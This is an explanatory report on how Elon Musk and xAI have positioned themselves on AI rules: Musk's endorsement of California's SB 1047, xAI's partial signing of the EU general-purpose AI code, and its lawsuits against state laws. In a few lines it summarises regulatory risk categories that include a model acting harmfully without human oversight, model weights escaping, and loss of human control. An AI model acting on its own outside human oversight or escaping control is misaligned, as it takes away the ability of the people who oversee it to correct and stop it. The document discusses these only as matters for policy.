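# xAI and Elon Musk on AI legislation and codes of practice

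## Musk, xAI and the rules in question

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in March 2023. It develops Grok, a family of models that produce text, images and video. Since 2024 Musk and the company have taken sides on AI rules in the United States and in Europe. Musk endorsed a California safety bill, xAI signed part of a European Union code of practice, and xAI later sued California, Colorado and Minnesota over laws that those states had passed. Whether one view of regulation runs through all of this depends a good deal on what each rule asks of a developer, and the rules have less in common than the phrase "AI legislation" suggests.

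### The company and its names

Musk runs xAI through its parent company, the rocket and satellite company SpaceX, where he is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman of the board. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. X has filed its own lawsuits against state laws on AI-generated content. The SpaceX purchase is relevant because some AI laws apply only above a revenue threshold, and SpaceX took in $18.7 billion in 2025, compared with xAI's $3.2 billion.

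In the same filing, made before it listed its shares, SpaceX treated both mergers as deals between companies under common control. It also told investors that Musk would be able to decide any matter that needs shareholder approval. Outside owners therefore could not easily overrule him on policy.

xAI, the developer of Grok, became SpaceXAI in July 2026 and SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, in October, after President Trump began urging the use of "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (The Standard, *Elon Musk renames SpaceXAI to SpaceX Super Intelligence*). It sues as X.AI LLC. "xAI" is the simplest name to use throughout, since the company had that name for most of the period.

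### Four kinds of rule

Safety duties for frontier models are meant to address rare but very large harms. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, and laws usually identify it by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Several set the threshold at 10^26 operations. SB 1047, the California bill that Musk endorsed, was of this type.

A later federal proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, shows how such duties work. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft in June 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework, a written plan for finding and limiting severe risks. Licensed outside auditors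 would check every six months whether the developer was following it. The draft calls a risk catastrophic if the foreseeable harm would kill or seriously injure over 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage, and would arise because a model helps to develop a weapon of mass destruction, conducts a cyberattack or acts harmfully on its own with no meaningful human oversight. A breach could cost the developer up to $1 million per violation per day.

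A disclosure law requires a developer to publish or report information but doesn't restrict how it builds the model. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, is a clear example. According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, developers must publish documentation on the sources and types of their training data, its intellectual property status, and any personal information or synthetic data in it. Disclosure and safety duties can overlap, though, since publishing a safety framework is also a disclosure. For this reason, Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that xAI's suit against AB 2013 could also invalidate parts of the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois if judges rule broadly that a state may not compel this sort of speech.

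Other laws regulate what an AI system may decide or produce. Colorado's SB 24-205, as signed in 2024, required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination in consequential decisions. *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (Cahill, 2026) lists eight fields where such decisions arise, including employment, lending and housing. Minnesota similarly restricts the images a system may produce by banning "nudification" technology, which puts realistic nudity into pictures of people. Training compute hardly matters under these laws. A small model inside a hiring tool can fall under Colorado's law, while a frontier model that nobody uses for consequential decisions may not.

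Voluntary codes apply only to companies that sign them, and their force depends on whether a law backs them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers providers one way to comply with a binding law, the AI Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last concerns "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most advanced general-purpose models. A provider that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show compliance another way. No law backs the pledge that technology executives signed at the White House in September 2026, with Musk in attendance. Jalopnik's *Why SpaceXAI Is Rebranding As SpaceXSI* (2026) calls it "not-legally-binding-at-all".

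### State laws and preemption

For American companies, most of these rules are state laws, because Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute. The US Constitution lets states legislate on a wide range of matters but makes federal law supreme where the two conflict. When federal law displaces state law, this is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law explicitly in a statute, and courts can also infer preemption, for instance where a company could not obey both laws at once.

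How much state law a federal statute overrides depends on its wording. It can set a floor, which overrides only weaker state laws, or a ceiling, which overrides stricter ones too. The June 2026 draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI systems, but not how people use them. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* compares it with a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn that would override state law only where it conflicts with the federal text.

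The six House members who sponsored the June draft introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to two committees that day. According to BillTrack50's summary, the bill would override new state duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but would leave consumer protection and the protection of minors to the states. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan is now reworking the bill so that it would preempt only less stringent state laws. A company that says it wants "a federal standard" could therefore mean either a floor that leaves California's stricter laws in place or a ceiling that overrides them.

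The argument for one national law is mostly about cost and speed. At a panel covered in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said a patchwork of state rules could disrupt innovation at a critical time. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte likewise presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent a patchwork. Critics answer that preemption could weaken state protections already in force, an objection that is strongest when the federal replacement is limited or does not yet exist.

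So far the critics have prevailed. The Senate rejected a broad preemption proposal by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. That November the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) published a letter in which members of Congress opposed both reviving preemption through the annual defence bill and a planned executive order with a similar aim. Trump issued an order in December anyway. Because a president cannot repeal state laws, the order directed the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband funding from states whose AI laws the department judged onerous.

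A bill that pairs preemption with strict federal duties gives each side something to dislike. When the June draft came out, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been sceptical of putting strict requirements on companies. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Delay also makes a deal harder, because each new state law is one more that somebody will defend. Although Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, Lau and colleagues still think the states may move faster.

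States can sometimes act without an AI law. On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's SpaceX under their general consumer protection laws over sexual images users made with Grok. "In the absence of federal action, AGs have stepped into the breach," Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, said in an interview in Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026).

### How a position becomes known

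A company's signature is better evidence of where it stands than a public statement. A statement takes little effort to make, the company can hedge it, and it concerns the bill as it read that day, which legislators may then amend. A signature commits the company to a fixed text, and anyone can compare its later conduct with that text. If the company could have signed more and chose not to, the part it left unsigned is also evidence of its position.

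Some lobbying records show which side an organisation took on a bill. In California, committee analyses list the organisations that registered support or opposition. Federal lobbying reports list the bills a company lobbied on, but the company doesn't have to disclose its position.

Suing is expensive and public, so xAI's lawsuit to block California's AB 2013 is clear evidence that it opposes that law, and it has continued the case after a defeat. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported on 5 March that a federal judge had refused a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped enforcement while the case continued. *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (Moreno, 2026) reported that by mid-May the company had asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to overturn that refusal. *9th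 Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) covered the 18 November appeal hearing.

Inferring a general policy from a lawsuit is much harder. Lawyers plead whatever grounds may win, and a free-speech argument against one statute will often apply to statutes that the client never had in mind. Ben Rashkovich is senior counsel at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a group that filed a brief against xAI in the California appeal. He told Transformer that one could "plausibly" read the suit as opposition to all government disclosure requirements for AI, but he also called it "a very doctrinal brief". He leaves room for the narrower reading even though he opposes the suit, which is a reason not to assume the broad one.

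Silence is weaker evidence than any of these. A company may say nothing about a bill because it expects the bill to fail, because a trade association speaks for it, because opposition would look bad, or because its small policy staff didn't get to it. It may also have given its view in a private meeting. To use invented numbers, if a company that favours a bill stays silent 80% of the time and one that opposes it stays silent 90% of the time, silence raises the chance of opposition from 50% to only about 53%. Silence deserves more weight when all the company's rivals have spoken, or when the company has a habit of speaking up. Musk, who comments on a great many public questions, arguably has that habit more than xAI does.

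Musk and xAI need separate treatment. Reporters tend to conflate them. *Musk's legal fight against US state AI laws grows* (Miller, 2026), for example, describes the suits as Musk's own fight, though the plaintiffs are his companies. The confusion is partly understandable, given how much control he has over them. On 4 October 2026 an X user asked whether SpaceXAI might become SpaceXSI, Musk replied "Yes, we will make that change", and within a week the company's account carried the new name. That reply was in effect a corporate announcement. But a post in which Musk says that a legislature should pass a bill doesn't commit xAI to anything. It is good evidence of what Musk thought that day and only indirect evidence of the company's position, unless the company then signs, lobbies or sues in line with it.

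### Timeline, August 2024 to November 2026

| Date | Rule | Act | Musk or xAI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2024 | California SB 1047 | Posted that the state should probably pass it | Musk |
| November 2024 | California AB 2655 (election deepfakes) | Sued to block it | Neither: X, before xAI bought it |
| April 2025 | Minnesota's election deepfake law | Sued to block it | X, as part of xAI |
| 31 July 2025 | EU code of practice | Announced that it would sign the safety and security chapter | xAI |
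| 29 December 2025 | California AB 2013 | Sued to block it | xAI |
| 5 March 2026 | California AB 2013 | Refusal of a preliminary injunction | Neither: federal court |
| 9 April 2026 | Colorado SB 24-205 | Sued to block it | xAI |
| May 2026 | California AB 2013 | Asked the Ninth Circuit to overturn the refusal | xAI |
| 27 July 2026 | Minnesota HF 1606 (nudification ban) | Sued to block it | xAI |
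| 4 September 2026 | Minnesota HF 1606 | Appealed against the refusal of a preliminary injunction | xAI |
| 29 September 2026 | White House voluntary pledge | Joined the signing | Musk, for xAI |
| 18 November 2026 | California AB 2013 | Argued its appeal before the Ninth Circuit | xAI |
| 23 November 2026 | Virginia and Oregon consumer protection laws | Suits against the company over Grok's sexual images | Neither: the two states |

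## Musk's support for California's SB 1047

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Musk endorsed it on 26 August 2024, in the last week of the legislative session. The State Assembly passed it two days later by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate the day after by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but its details still show how much regulation Musk was prepared to accept.

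### What the bill required

The final text, the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million. The developer calculated the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training, so a company with its own data centre would have priced the run as if it had rented the machines. Fine-tuning (training an existing model further on extra data) could also bring a developer under the bill if it started from a covered model and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset both compute thresholds each year, but not the dollar thresholds, which rose only with inflation.

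The bill's duties concerned "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also meant harm on that scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Other harms of comparable severity also counted. The bill didn't define "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, such as in a chemistry textbook.

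The bill required a developer to take reasonable care that its model did not pose an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, or of materially enabling someone else to cause it. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything other than training, testing and legal compliance. Reasonable care is a familiar standard in American negligence law, but engineers have little they can measure to tell whether they have met it. The bill listed some relevant considerations, such as how the developer's precautions compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, but none was conclusive.

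Before training a covered model, the developer had to write and implement a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out the protections against critical harm, the testing procedure, and the conditions for shutting the model down. Testing had to account for ways people might later modify the model, such as removing its safeguards. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it, and the developer had to make senior staff responsible for compliance.

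The developer also had to publish the protocol and send a copy to the state attorney general. It could black out passages only where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or information already confidential by law. The attorney general could ask for the full version. The developer had 30 days to publish the new text after any material change.

Before training, a developer also needed to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run, the model, and any derivatives the developer controlled. This requirement did not extend to copies that other people had downloaded, an important limit for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The duty of reasonable care did cover many altered copies, though, so a company releasing its weights had to consider what strangers might do with them. That duty helps explain the objections made on behalf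 of open-source AI.

Under the bill, a developer releasing a model also had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep enough detail about the tests for a third party to repeat them. Within 30 days of release, and every year after that, the developer had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. From January 2026, an outside auditor had to check compliance annually, and the developer had to publish the auditor's report with the same limited redactions.

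SB 1047 would have required developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had happened. The bill counted an incident only if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Such incidents could include the theft or escape of a model's weights, a model acting without a user's request, or a critical failure of the controls on a model.

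Employees could take concerns to the attorney general or the state Labor Commissioner, and the developer could not stop them or retaliate. This protection also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical-harm risks. It applied even if the model was below the compute threshold or nobody had broken a law, as long as the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Each developer also had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who used it.

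The bill let the attorney general sue to enforce these requirements. From 2026, a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, could bring a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. The attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages, and court orders. The bill set no fine for a developer that merely published its protocol late and harmed nobody, but a court could order it to publish.

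SB 1047 was stricter than a disclosure law. Besides requiring publication, it banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and the attorney general could ask a court to enforce that ban before any harm occurred.

### Musk's endorsement and his reasons

Musk sounded reluctant in backing SB 1047. He called it "a tough call" that would "make some people upset", then wrote that California "should probably pass" the bill. According to TRT World's *Elon Musk urges California to pass bill requiring safety tests on AI models* (2024), his stated reason was that he had for over 20 years advocated regulating AI the way governments regulate any product or technology that is "a potential risk to the public".

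Musk's argument is short but respectable, and it doesn't depend on AI having already caused a disaster or on any particular forecast of one. Regulators set safety requirements for cars, aircraft and medicines because the people exposed to the danger can't check the product themselves and haven't all agreed to take the risk. Musk already works under such rules because he runs a car maker and a rocket company. If a frontier model could help someone cause mass casualties, it seems that those who want to exempt it from similar rules should have to justify the exemption.

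The comparison is weaker on testing. Engineers agree on how to crash-test a car, but there is no equally settled test for whether a model would give real help to someone building a biological weapon. SB 1047 left each developer to devise its own tests, which auditors, the attorney general and eventually the courts would judge. This could be seen as a sensible way to avoid prescribing tests while the science is immature, or as leaving companies to find out only in court what the law required. Musk took no view on this in his post and named no provision that he particularly liked or disliked.

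Business Insider's *Elon Musk says he's backing California's controversial AI bill* (2024) reported that in later posts Musk called supporting the bill a "bitter pill" and presented it as consistent with what he had been saying for two decades. He also wrote that most of the xAI team was in Palo Alto, "so this affects us too". He was right that the bill affected xAI, but the team's location had little to do with it, because the bill defined a developer by what it trained, regardless of where it was based. Moving to Texas would not by itself have taken xAI outside the bill's definition, though a company with no business in California might have had constitutional arguments against being covered.

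Musk posted his support from his own account, and it was not a position of xAI's. Neither Business Insider nor *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (Hetzner, 2024) mentions a letter or a registration by the company. An early committee list of supporters and opponents would be poor evidence of xAI's position, because legislators later rewrote the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), was for a hearing on 2 April, nearly five months before Musk's post, and described the text of 20 March.

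### Which Grok models the bill would have covered

Published estimates of training compute show roughly how SB 1047 would have applied to xAI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that xAI used 3.0 × 10^25 operations to train Grok 2, its newest model when Musk posted, and 4.6 × 10^26 to train Grok 3, which it released in February 2025. Epoch based both estimates on training time, the available hardware, and published material and statements from xAI and Musk. It grades both as "high-precision", a better grade than it gives models whose compute it had to infer from test scores.

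Grok 2 did not meet the bill's criteria, which required a model to exceed both a training cost of $100 million and a compute threshold. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) estimates that Grok 2 cost $107 million to train at cloud rental prices, but its compute was only 30% of the threshold. xAI therefore probably had no model on the market that the bill would have covered on the day Musk endorsed it.

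By Epoch's estimate, training Grok 3 took more than four times the compute threshold. Shilov reported for Tom's Hardware that Musk claimed pretraining had taken ten times as much computing power as Grok 2. Ten times Epoch's figure for Grok 2 is 3 × 10^26 operations, which is lower than Epoch's estimate for Grok 3 but still three times the threshold.

Grok 3 probably also passed the $100 million cost test, though this is an inference from the computation used and chip rental prices. xAI used Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs at most about 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, or 3.6 × 10^18 per hour, in the 16-bit arithmetic that Stanford HAI uses for comparison. At that rate, 4.6 × 10^26 operations would take at least 129 million chip-hours. Epoch AI assumed a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per chip-hour in its cost estimate for the later Grok 4. At $2, Grok 3 would have cost at least about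 $260 million, or about $130 million if xAI had done everything in 8-bit arithmetic, at which the chip is about twice as fast. The true cost was probably a good deal higher than either figure, because real training runs get well below a chip's theoretical maximum. Prices at the start of training may have differed from Epoch's, but they would have had to be very low to bring the total under $100 million.

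| Model | Training compute (estimate) | Training cost at rental prices (estimate) | Covered by SB 1047? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 3.0 × 10^25 | $107 million | No, too little compute |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | At least $130 million to $260 million, by the calculation above | Yes |

California statutes normally take effect on the 1 January after they pass, so SB 1047 would have applied from January 2025. Training of Grok 3 had almost certainly begun before then, and xAI could have argued that the duties attached to the start of training, including the written protocol and the shutdown capability, came too late for this model. The release duties would have been much harder to avoid. Before releasing the model in February, xAI would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, record its tests in repeatable detail, put safeguards in place, and hold the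 model back if an unreasonable risk remained. A senior officer would have had to sign a compliance statement by March. From then on, xAI would have had 72 hours to report any safety incident, and from January 2026 it would have needed an outside auditor.

A model that xAI began training in 2025 would have been subject to every duty in SB 1047 from the start. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. If that figure is taken as the cost of computing, the maximum penalty for a violation that hurt someone or created an imminent danger would have been $49 million for a first violation and $147 million for a later one.

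The bill had separate rules for companies operating computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. It required them to identify customers able to train a covered model and to be able to shut down those customers' machines. At 16-bit speed, 100,000 H100 chips can perform 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second, just under the threshold, and Shilov reported that xAI planned to expand its cluster to 200,000 chips. But these rules applied only when a customer used the machines, so they would not have covered xAI's training of Grok.

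### Opponents and supporters

Most of xAI's large competitors opposed the bill. OpenAI came out against it the week before Musk's post and argued, as Fortune (2024) reported, that Congress rather than the states should make such rules. Meta and Google also objected. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called it "ignominious" and said it would essentially kill open-source AI. Fortune also listed three California Democrats among the opponents: Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker; Representative Ro Khanna; and London Breed, San Francisco's mayor. The opposition therefore included members of a party that tends to favour regulation, as well as AI companies.

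Hetzner quotes Wiener as agreeing with OpenAI that the federal government ought to handle the issue, but citing Congress's record on data privacy, social media and net neutrality as a reason not to wait. The strength of OpenAI's argument depends on how likely a federal law was. A state law would have added burden for little benefit if Congress had been about to legislate, but otherwise leaving the issue to the federal government meant in practice having no law for some time. The closest federal rule to SB 1047 was a Biden executive order that used the same compute figure, and Hetzner noted at the time that the next president could easily undo it.

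Anthropic took a middle position, which Business Insider described as cautious approval. The outlet quoted a letter to Newsom in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that parts of the bill still seemed "concerning or ambiguous to us". Musk's post listed no reservations about the text, so it was warmer in that respect. It was also much less informative than Amodei's letter, which showed that particular provisions troubled him.

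The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, which in California means they promoted it in the legislature. Their joint release after the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), called the decision a setback for responsible AI development. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI on safety since 2023.

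The connection makes it more likely that Musk had heard a well-informed case for the bill, and it is a reason not to treat his support and the sponsor's as wholly independent. It is weak evidence for anything more. Hendrycks had publicly worried about catastrophic AI risk before he advised xAI, and Wiener, the bill's author, was no ally of Musk's. According to Business Insider, the two had clashed over a law on whether schools may notify parents about a child's gender identity.

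### The charge that Musk wanted to slow his rivals

Musk had motives for wanting OpenAI to slow down. Hetzner recounts that he co-founded it in 2015, fell out with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and had sued it twice by the time of his post. xAI was a year old and trying to catch up. If a law delayed every frontier developer by, say, three months, the leader would lose three months of its lead in the market, while a company that was still behind would lose less and gain time to build data centres. On this view, Musk could accept a burden on xAI because the law would burden OpenAI more. The post also carried very little risk for him, since xAI had no covered model and Newsom could still veto the bill.

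Musk replied that the bill would also bind xAI, which had offices in Palo Alto. The bill's text supports him, because its thresholds applied to any developer, with no exemption for newcomers and no rule aimed at OpenAI's corporate structure or its partnership with Microsoft. Some requirements, such as writing a protocol and hiring an auditor, would have cost a small developer about as much as a large one, so the burden would have been proportionally heavier for xAI. But xAI could afford it, having raised $6 billion that May.

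Compute estimates are evidence against the charge that Musk backed SB 1047 to hinder OpenAI and spare xAI, because xAI was apparently the first company to cross the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. In the summer of 2024, the leading models were close together and all below the threshold. Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10^25 operations for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 3.6 × 10^25 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.0 × 10^25 for xAI's Grok 2. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok 3 as the first model in its dataset to pass 10^26. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in the same month as Grok 3, is 6.4 × 10^25, but that estimate is rough and the true number may well be above the threshold.

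When Musk posted his support for SB 1047, xAI had just opened its Memphis cluster, and he must have expected the next Grok to use far more computing power than the last. It is therefore hard to believe that he expected the bill to affect only his competitors.

The more modest version, in which a general delay helps whoever is behind, is harder to dismiss. It requires only that Musk believed OpenAI had more to lose, not that xAI would get special treatment. But sincere concern about catastrophic risk would have led to much the same behaviour, so the endorsement alone can't distinguish between the two motives. xAI's later lawsuits against other state laws are better evidence.

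### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September (Newsom, 2024). He objected mainly that it selected models by cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security".

Part of this objection is strong. The Government Operations Agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but the $100 million floor was in the statute, so a model that cost less would have stayed outside the bill however dangerous it was. Within months, a Chinese developer had released DeepSeek-V3, a highly capable model. Stanford HAI's report puts its cost at about $6 million, while noting that some reports dispute the figure and put the real cost of development much higher. The argument for a threshold is that severe new dangers will probably appear first in the largest models,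 and that a rule covering small ones would burden thousands of developers whose models pose no such risk. That is a reason to start with the largest models, but not to prevent the law from covering a dangerous cheap one later.

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wrote that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This objection is less persuasive against a law about mass casualties. A company might use a frontier model only to answer customers' questions about their orders, but someone who stole its weights could use it for other things. Wiener was worried about what the model could do, and a regulator can learn little about that from the customer's purpose. Newsom's approach better suits laws like Colorado's, which concern unfair decisions about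 people.

His third complaint was that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading, and that any framework had to keep pace with the technology. To keep pace, the bill provided for the agency to revise the compute thresholds every year, but only from 2027. Epoch projected in 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If the threshold had stayed fixed, a rule for a few exceptional models would have covered a large part of the industry within five years.

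Business groups welcomed the decision. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, said that the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered California's position as its global hub. Newsom had also raised concerns about innovation in his veto message, but he rejected the argument that there was no problem to solve, wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and said that safety protocols "must be adopted". He also disagreed with those who would leave the matter to Washington, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

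Wiener responded on X that the veto was a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations. According to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, he also complained that Newsom had faulted the bill for, among other things, not going far enough. He had some reason to be irritated, because meeting one of Newsom's objections by covering small models would have widened the bill, while meeting another by looking only at risky uses would have narrowed it. Newsom announced that a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, would help the state develop workable guardrails. A year later he signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to the bill.

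## The EU code of practice: one chapter signed, two refused

SB 1047 never took effect, so Musk's endorsement did not commit xAI to anything. The European Union's AI Act was already law in July 2025, when xAI had to decide whether to sign the accompanying code of practice. The company signed the chapter on safety and security but not the chapters on transparency and copyright.

### How the code relates to the law

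Article 53 of the Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, one that people can use for many different tasks. The provider must document the model for regulators and for companies that build products on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training content. Article 55 also requires providers whose models carry systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against digital and physical attack.

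Which article applies to a model depends first on its training compute. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the threshold is 10^23 operations for a general-purpose model and 10^25 for one with systemic risk. The higher threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 1047. Epoch AI estimates that even Grok 2 exceeded 10^25 operations, and CSET lists Grok 3 as a model with systemic risk.

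xAI therefore could not have avoided Article 55 by signing nothing. Independent experts drafted the code. As the European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), its transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and its safety and security chapter to Article 55. A company that follows a chapter it has signed can point to that as evidence of compliance.

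Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General Purpose AI Models Published* notes that the code doesn't cover one duty in Article 53, the duty to publish a summary of training content. xAI had to publish that summary whichever chapters it signed.

### The safety duties xAI accepted

The safety chapter first requires a provider to write a framework explaining how it will assess and limit systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, hosts a web copy of the text as *Safety & Security Chapter*. The framework must describe how the provider decides whether a risk is acceptable, what protections it will add as its models become more capable, and who in the company is responsible. The provider must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its existing models have reached. It must settle the framework at least two weeks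 before putting the model on the EU market, and give an unredacted copy within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. After that, it must review the framework at least once a year and record any failure to follow it.

The provider then identifies the risks its model poses. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of human control; offensive cyber capability; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other large-scale risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, and write scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm. This range of risks is broader than the "critical harm" in SB 1047, since large-scale manipulation could count even if nobody died.

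For each risk, the provider collects outside information, such as incident records and forecasts, and tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art. Some of the testing must be open-ended, since a fixed set of questions may miss unexpected capabilities. The provider then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a rating such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of a number, if the provider can support it.

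The provider then decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing the model with tiers it has defined in advance, mainly by capability. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model has reached. For example, a company might set one tier for cyberattacks at exploiting known software flaws and the next at breaking into a well-defended network without human help. If its model had reached only the lower tier, the company would still have to leave a safety margin in case the tests had underestimated the model's capabilities. If the risk were unacceptable, the company would have to add protections and restart the assessment.

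These protections can be safety measures, which limit what the model does or who may use it, or security measures, which make the model harder to steal or tamper with. The AI Office expected some of this work to take time. In its FAQ, the European Commission (2025) gave cybersecurity as an example and said the office would treat signatories who had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith.

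The chapter leaves the most important judgement, how much risk is acceptable, to the company. CSET sees value in making companies commit to their criteria beforehand, because they then can't quietly relax them just before a launch. But a company can still revise its framework if it logs the change and the reason. Under SB 1047, a court could have overruled a developer that thought its model safe enough to release. The EU chapter goes into much more detail than SB 1047 about how to assess risk, but sets a less definite limit on how much risk is acceptable.

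Before release, the provider must also write a model report for the AI Office that explains in detail why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. The public may see very little of it. CSET points out that a provider has to publish summaries of its framework and report only if the model could pose more risk than others already on the market, and then only as far as publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. SB 1047's publication requirement had no such conditions.

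Outside evaluators make up for some of this secrecy. After release, the provider must give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version of the model, to its written reasoning where that exists, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that count as similarly safe to, or safer than, a comparable model are exempt. The provider can't train on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The limit on delays is valuable because a company could otherwise give researchers access and then suppress an embarrassing result.

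Providers must track serious incidents and report them to the authorities. The drafters wanted companies to have a system for this before anything went wrong, since staff may overwrite or lose the relevant records before they recognise an incident. They also wrote that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason not to report.

The chapter also covers how the company organises itself. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that a provider must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and checking that the system works. The people assigned these responsibilities need enough staff, money, information and computing power to carry them out. The Commission published this guidance 15 months after the code, partly because the section on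 assigning responsibilities needed clarification.

xAI accepted all of this by signing, but its signature doesn't prove that it has complied. The commitment is also easier to leave than a law, because a signatory can withdraw at any time. If the Commission updates the code, companies decide again whether to sign.

### The chapters xAI left out

The transparency chapter is the less controversial of the two that xAI refused. It gives providers a standard form for documenting a model. Regulators need this information to supervise the provider, and companies that build on the model, such as a bank that puts Grok into a customer service tool, need it to understand what the model can and can't do. Article 53 requires providers to supply the documentation whether or not they use the form.

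The copyright chapter, which the Future of Life Institute also hosts, has five measures:

- The provider must write a copyright policy, keep it up to date and make particular people responsible for it.
- Its web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training, must not get round paywalls or other access controls. They must also skip sites that EU courts or authorities recognise as persistent commercial-scale infringers.
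- The crawlers must obey robots.txt, a file in which a website states what automated visitors may collect, and other suitable machine-readable opt-outs.
- The provider must use proportionate safeguards to stop the model from reproducing protected training content unlawfully, and must prohibit infringing uses in its terms.
- Rightsholders must have a contact point and a way to complain, and the provider must deal with complaints within a reasonable time.

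A signatory that follows the chapter shows that it has the kind of policy the Act requires, but copyright holders can still sue it, and a court can still find that it infringed copyright.

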